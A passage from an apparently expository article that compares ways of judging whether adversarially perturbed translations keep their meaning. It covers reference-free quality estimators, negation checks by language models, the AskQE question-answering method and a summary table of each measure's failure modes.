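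A smaller omission is more debatable. ATO-Direct changed a phrase about athletes' interests to include "run interests", and NLLB left out "run". Kalikman and colleagues suggest that NLLB could have translated "run interests" as *Laufinteressen* ("running interests"). But most readers would take "run" for a typing mistake, so omitting it may be the best translation.

They don't report xCOMET scores for these examples, so we can't tell whether the omissions lowered the scores. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *AskQE*. They used GPT-4o to plant errors in good translations of COVID-19 material, including minor errors such as misspellings and synonyms, and critical ones such as omissions and altered meanings. Scores from the reference-free version of xCOMET fell as the errors became more serious.

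So this estimator is at least somewhat sensitive to omissions. But we can't tell from an average over many planted errors how often the score stays high when a particular word or sentence is missing. One could measure this by deleting one clause at a time from good translations and counting how many still pass the threshold.

### Reversed meaning

There is less evidence on reversals than we might expect. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how language models handle negation, notes that researchers have widely reported that automatic metrics misjudge whether a translation keeps a negation. It therefore uses COMET-Kiwi, a reference-free estimator, only for overall quality and checks negation with another method. But it cites a 2021 study for the problem, and xCOMET and MetricX have improved on the metrics of that time. In the doctors' study by Mehandru and colleagues, COMET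 labels passed risky translations, which also suggests that metrics can miss reversals.

A simple test would score the Chinese sentence 约翰·拜登刚刚赢得了大选 twice, once as a translation of the English sentence in which Biden won and once as a translation of the one in which he lost. A useful estimator should score the second pair much lower. Repeating this on a few hundred reversals, with bilingual readers checking each pair, would measure how well the estimator detects them.

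Kim and colleagues replaced names in human reference translations and checked whether metrics then gave the same system translation a lower score. xCOMET gave a higher score with the wrong name in the reference in 27% of cases, and MetricX did so in 23%.

This result is questionable because chrF rose by 43 points on average in the same test, although swapping a name should normally remove matching characters. The altered references therefore probably differed from the clean ones in some other way. Even if only the names had differed, the test would not measure how well reference-free versions detect a wrong name in a translation.

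### Asking a language model a narrower question

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* uses a language model to judge whether the main clause of a translation is affirmative or negated. The researchers then compare this label with the known answer for the source. A translation also fails if its main clause is missing or unclear. The models did well on this test, though they passed slightly less often when the source contained a negation.

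Labeling a specific property, such as whether a sentence is negated, is easier to check than a similarity rating from 1 to 10, because each label is either right or wrong. It also avoids the back-translation. But it detects only changes in the property being labeled. "John Biden just won the election" and "John Biden just lost the election" are both affirmative, so a check on negation would miss the reversal in meaning.

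An evaluator could ask instead whether x′ and y′ agree on who did what to whom, and with what result. This would cover the difference between "won" and "lost", but bring back some of the vagueness of a general rating. Evaluators would need to check the judge's answers against those of bilingual readers, particularly if the attacker can use the judge during the search.

### Questions about the returned sentence

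AskQE, the method that Ki and colleagues tested with their planted errors, still uses a round trip but compares answers to questions instead of whole sentences. They designed it for people who can't read the target language. For a perturbed sentence, it would work like this:

1. GPT-4o lists facts that follow from x′, and a separate model discards any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions about x′, using the remaining facts as a guide.
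3. The language model answers each question twice, once from x′ and once from x̂′.
4. A similarity score compares each pair of answers, and the average over all questions is the AskQE score.

With N questions, and aᵢ and âᵢ for the answers to question i from x′ and x̂′, this is

AskQE = (1/N) × Σ sim(aᵢ, âᵢ)

Ki and colleagues tried several similarity scores, including BLEU, chrF and word-level F1, which measures how much the words in two answers overlap. The best version used Llama 3 70B to generate the questions and answers. Google Translate produced the back-translations.

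The method can distinguish the two reconstructions that BLEU couldn't. In an invented example, the questions are "Who is the sentence about?" and "What was his result in the election?". The second column gives the answers from x′.

| Question | From x′ | From "just won" | From "recently lost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sentence about? | John Biden | John Biden | John Biden |
| What was his result in the election? | Lost | Won | Lost |
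| AskQE score with F1 | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

BLEU gave both reconstructions a score of 38. AskQE gives the paraphrase full marks and the reversal half marks, because only the reversal changes an answer. It can also prevent the false alarm about the doctor in the Turkish example, because the answer to "Who was tired?" is "the doctor" whether the returned sentence says "he" or "she".

The result depends on which questions are asked. If both had been about who took part in the election, the reversal would have scored 1. All the questions come from the source, so a translation that adds a false statement may still give the same answers. A language model may also struggle to write a sensible question about odd input, such as methods that "mince to people".

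The average F1 score was 0.815 for planted misspellings and 0.496 for planted changes in meaning. Critical errors scored lower than minor ones in all five language pairs. This is good evidence that the method is more sensitive to meaning than to spelling. The results don't show how well a threshold would separate individual translations, and even misspellings, which shouldn't change any answer, scored well below 1.

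Ki and colleagues also tested AskQE on real errors in biomedical translations. In their abstract, they report that it correlates more highly with human ratings than other quality-estimation metrics do, but in their introduction they call the correlation comparable. In both places, they report that AskQE led to more accurate decisions about whether to accept a translation.

They concede that back-translation adds noise, but argue that a good backward system is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst make the method too cautious. Erring toward caution is reasonable in a hospital, where a false alarm does less harm than a dangerous instruction, but in an evaluation of attacks, a false alarm counts as a successful attack.

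The first half is too optimistic, because in the "bat" example a good backward system hides the error and every answer matches. Ki and colleagues used back-translation because answering questions directly from the foreign text worked less well in their tests. With a language model that reads both languages equally well, an evaluator could answer the questions from y′ without back-translating it.

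### The measures compared

| Measure | Meaning preservation or translation fidelity? | What it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in BLEU or chrF against the original reference | Fidelity, but only if x′ means the same as x | A human translation of x | Penalises correct translations of changed words and misses wrong translations that stay the same |
| Similarity of y and y′ | Fidelity, but only if x′ means the same as x | The victim's two outputs | Gives full marks when "won" becomes "lost" and the output doesn't change |
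| Sentence-vector similarity of x and x′ | Meaning preservation | A sentence-vector model | Can give opposite meanings a high score |
| Language model's rating of x and x′ | Meaning preservation | A language model and a threshold | Can accept fragments and invented details, especially when the attack uses its feedback |
| Perplexity of x′ | Neither; it measures how predictable the text is | A language model | Can stay low for ungrammatical text after a search has optimised it |
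| Similarity of y′ to the attacker's target | Neither in general; it measures whether the attacker got the intended output | A target sentence and a threshold | Ignores every other mistranslation |
| Round-trip BLEU | Fidelity | A backward model | Counts paraphrases and backward errors against the victim, and misses errors that disappear on the way back |
| Doubly round-trip translation | Fidelity | A backward model, a reference for x and a second forward translation | Can discard the victim's most garbled outputs and keep some false alarms |
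| Reference-free quality estimation | Fidelity, mixed with fluency | A trained model that covers both languages | Hard to interpret on unnatural input, with uncertain detection of reversals and omissions |
| Language model asked about one feature, such as negation | Fidelity for that feature | A language model and the correct answer for x′ | Misses errors that the question doesn't cover |
| AskQE | Fidelity | A backward system and a language model that writes and answers questions | Misses errors that disappear on the way back or that no question covers |
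| Bilingual readers | Either, if they judge x against x′ and x′ against y′ separately | People who know both languages | Slow and expensive, so samples are small and averages uncertain |
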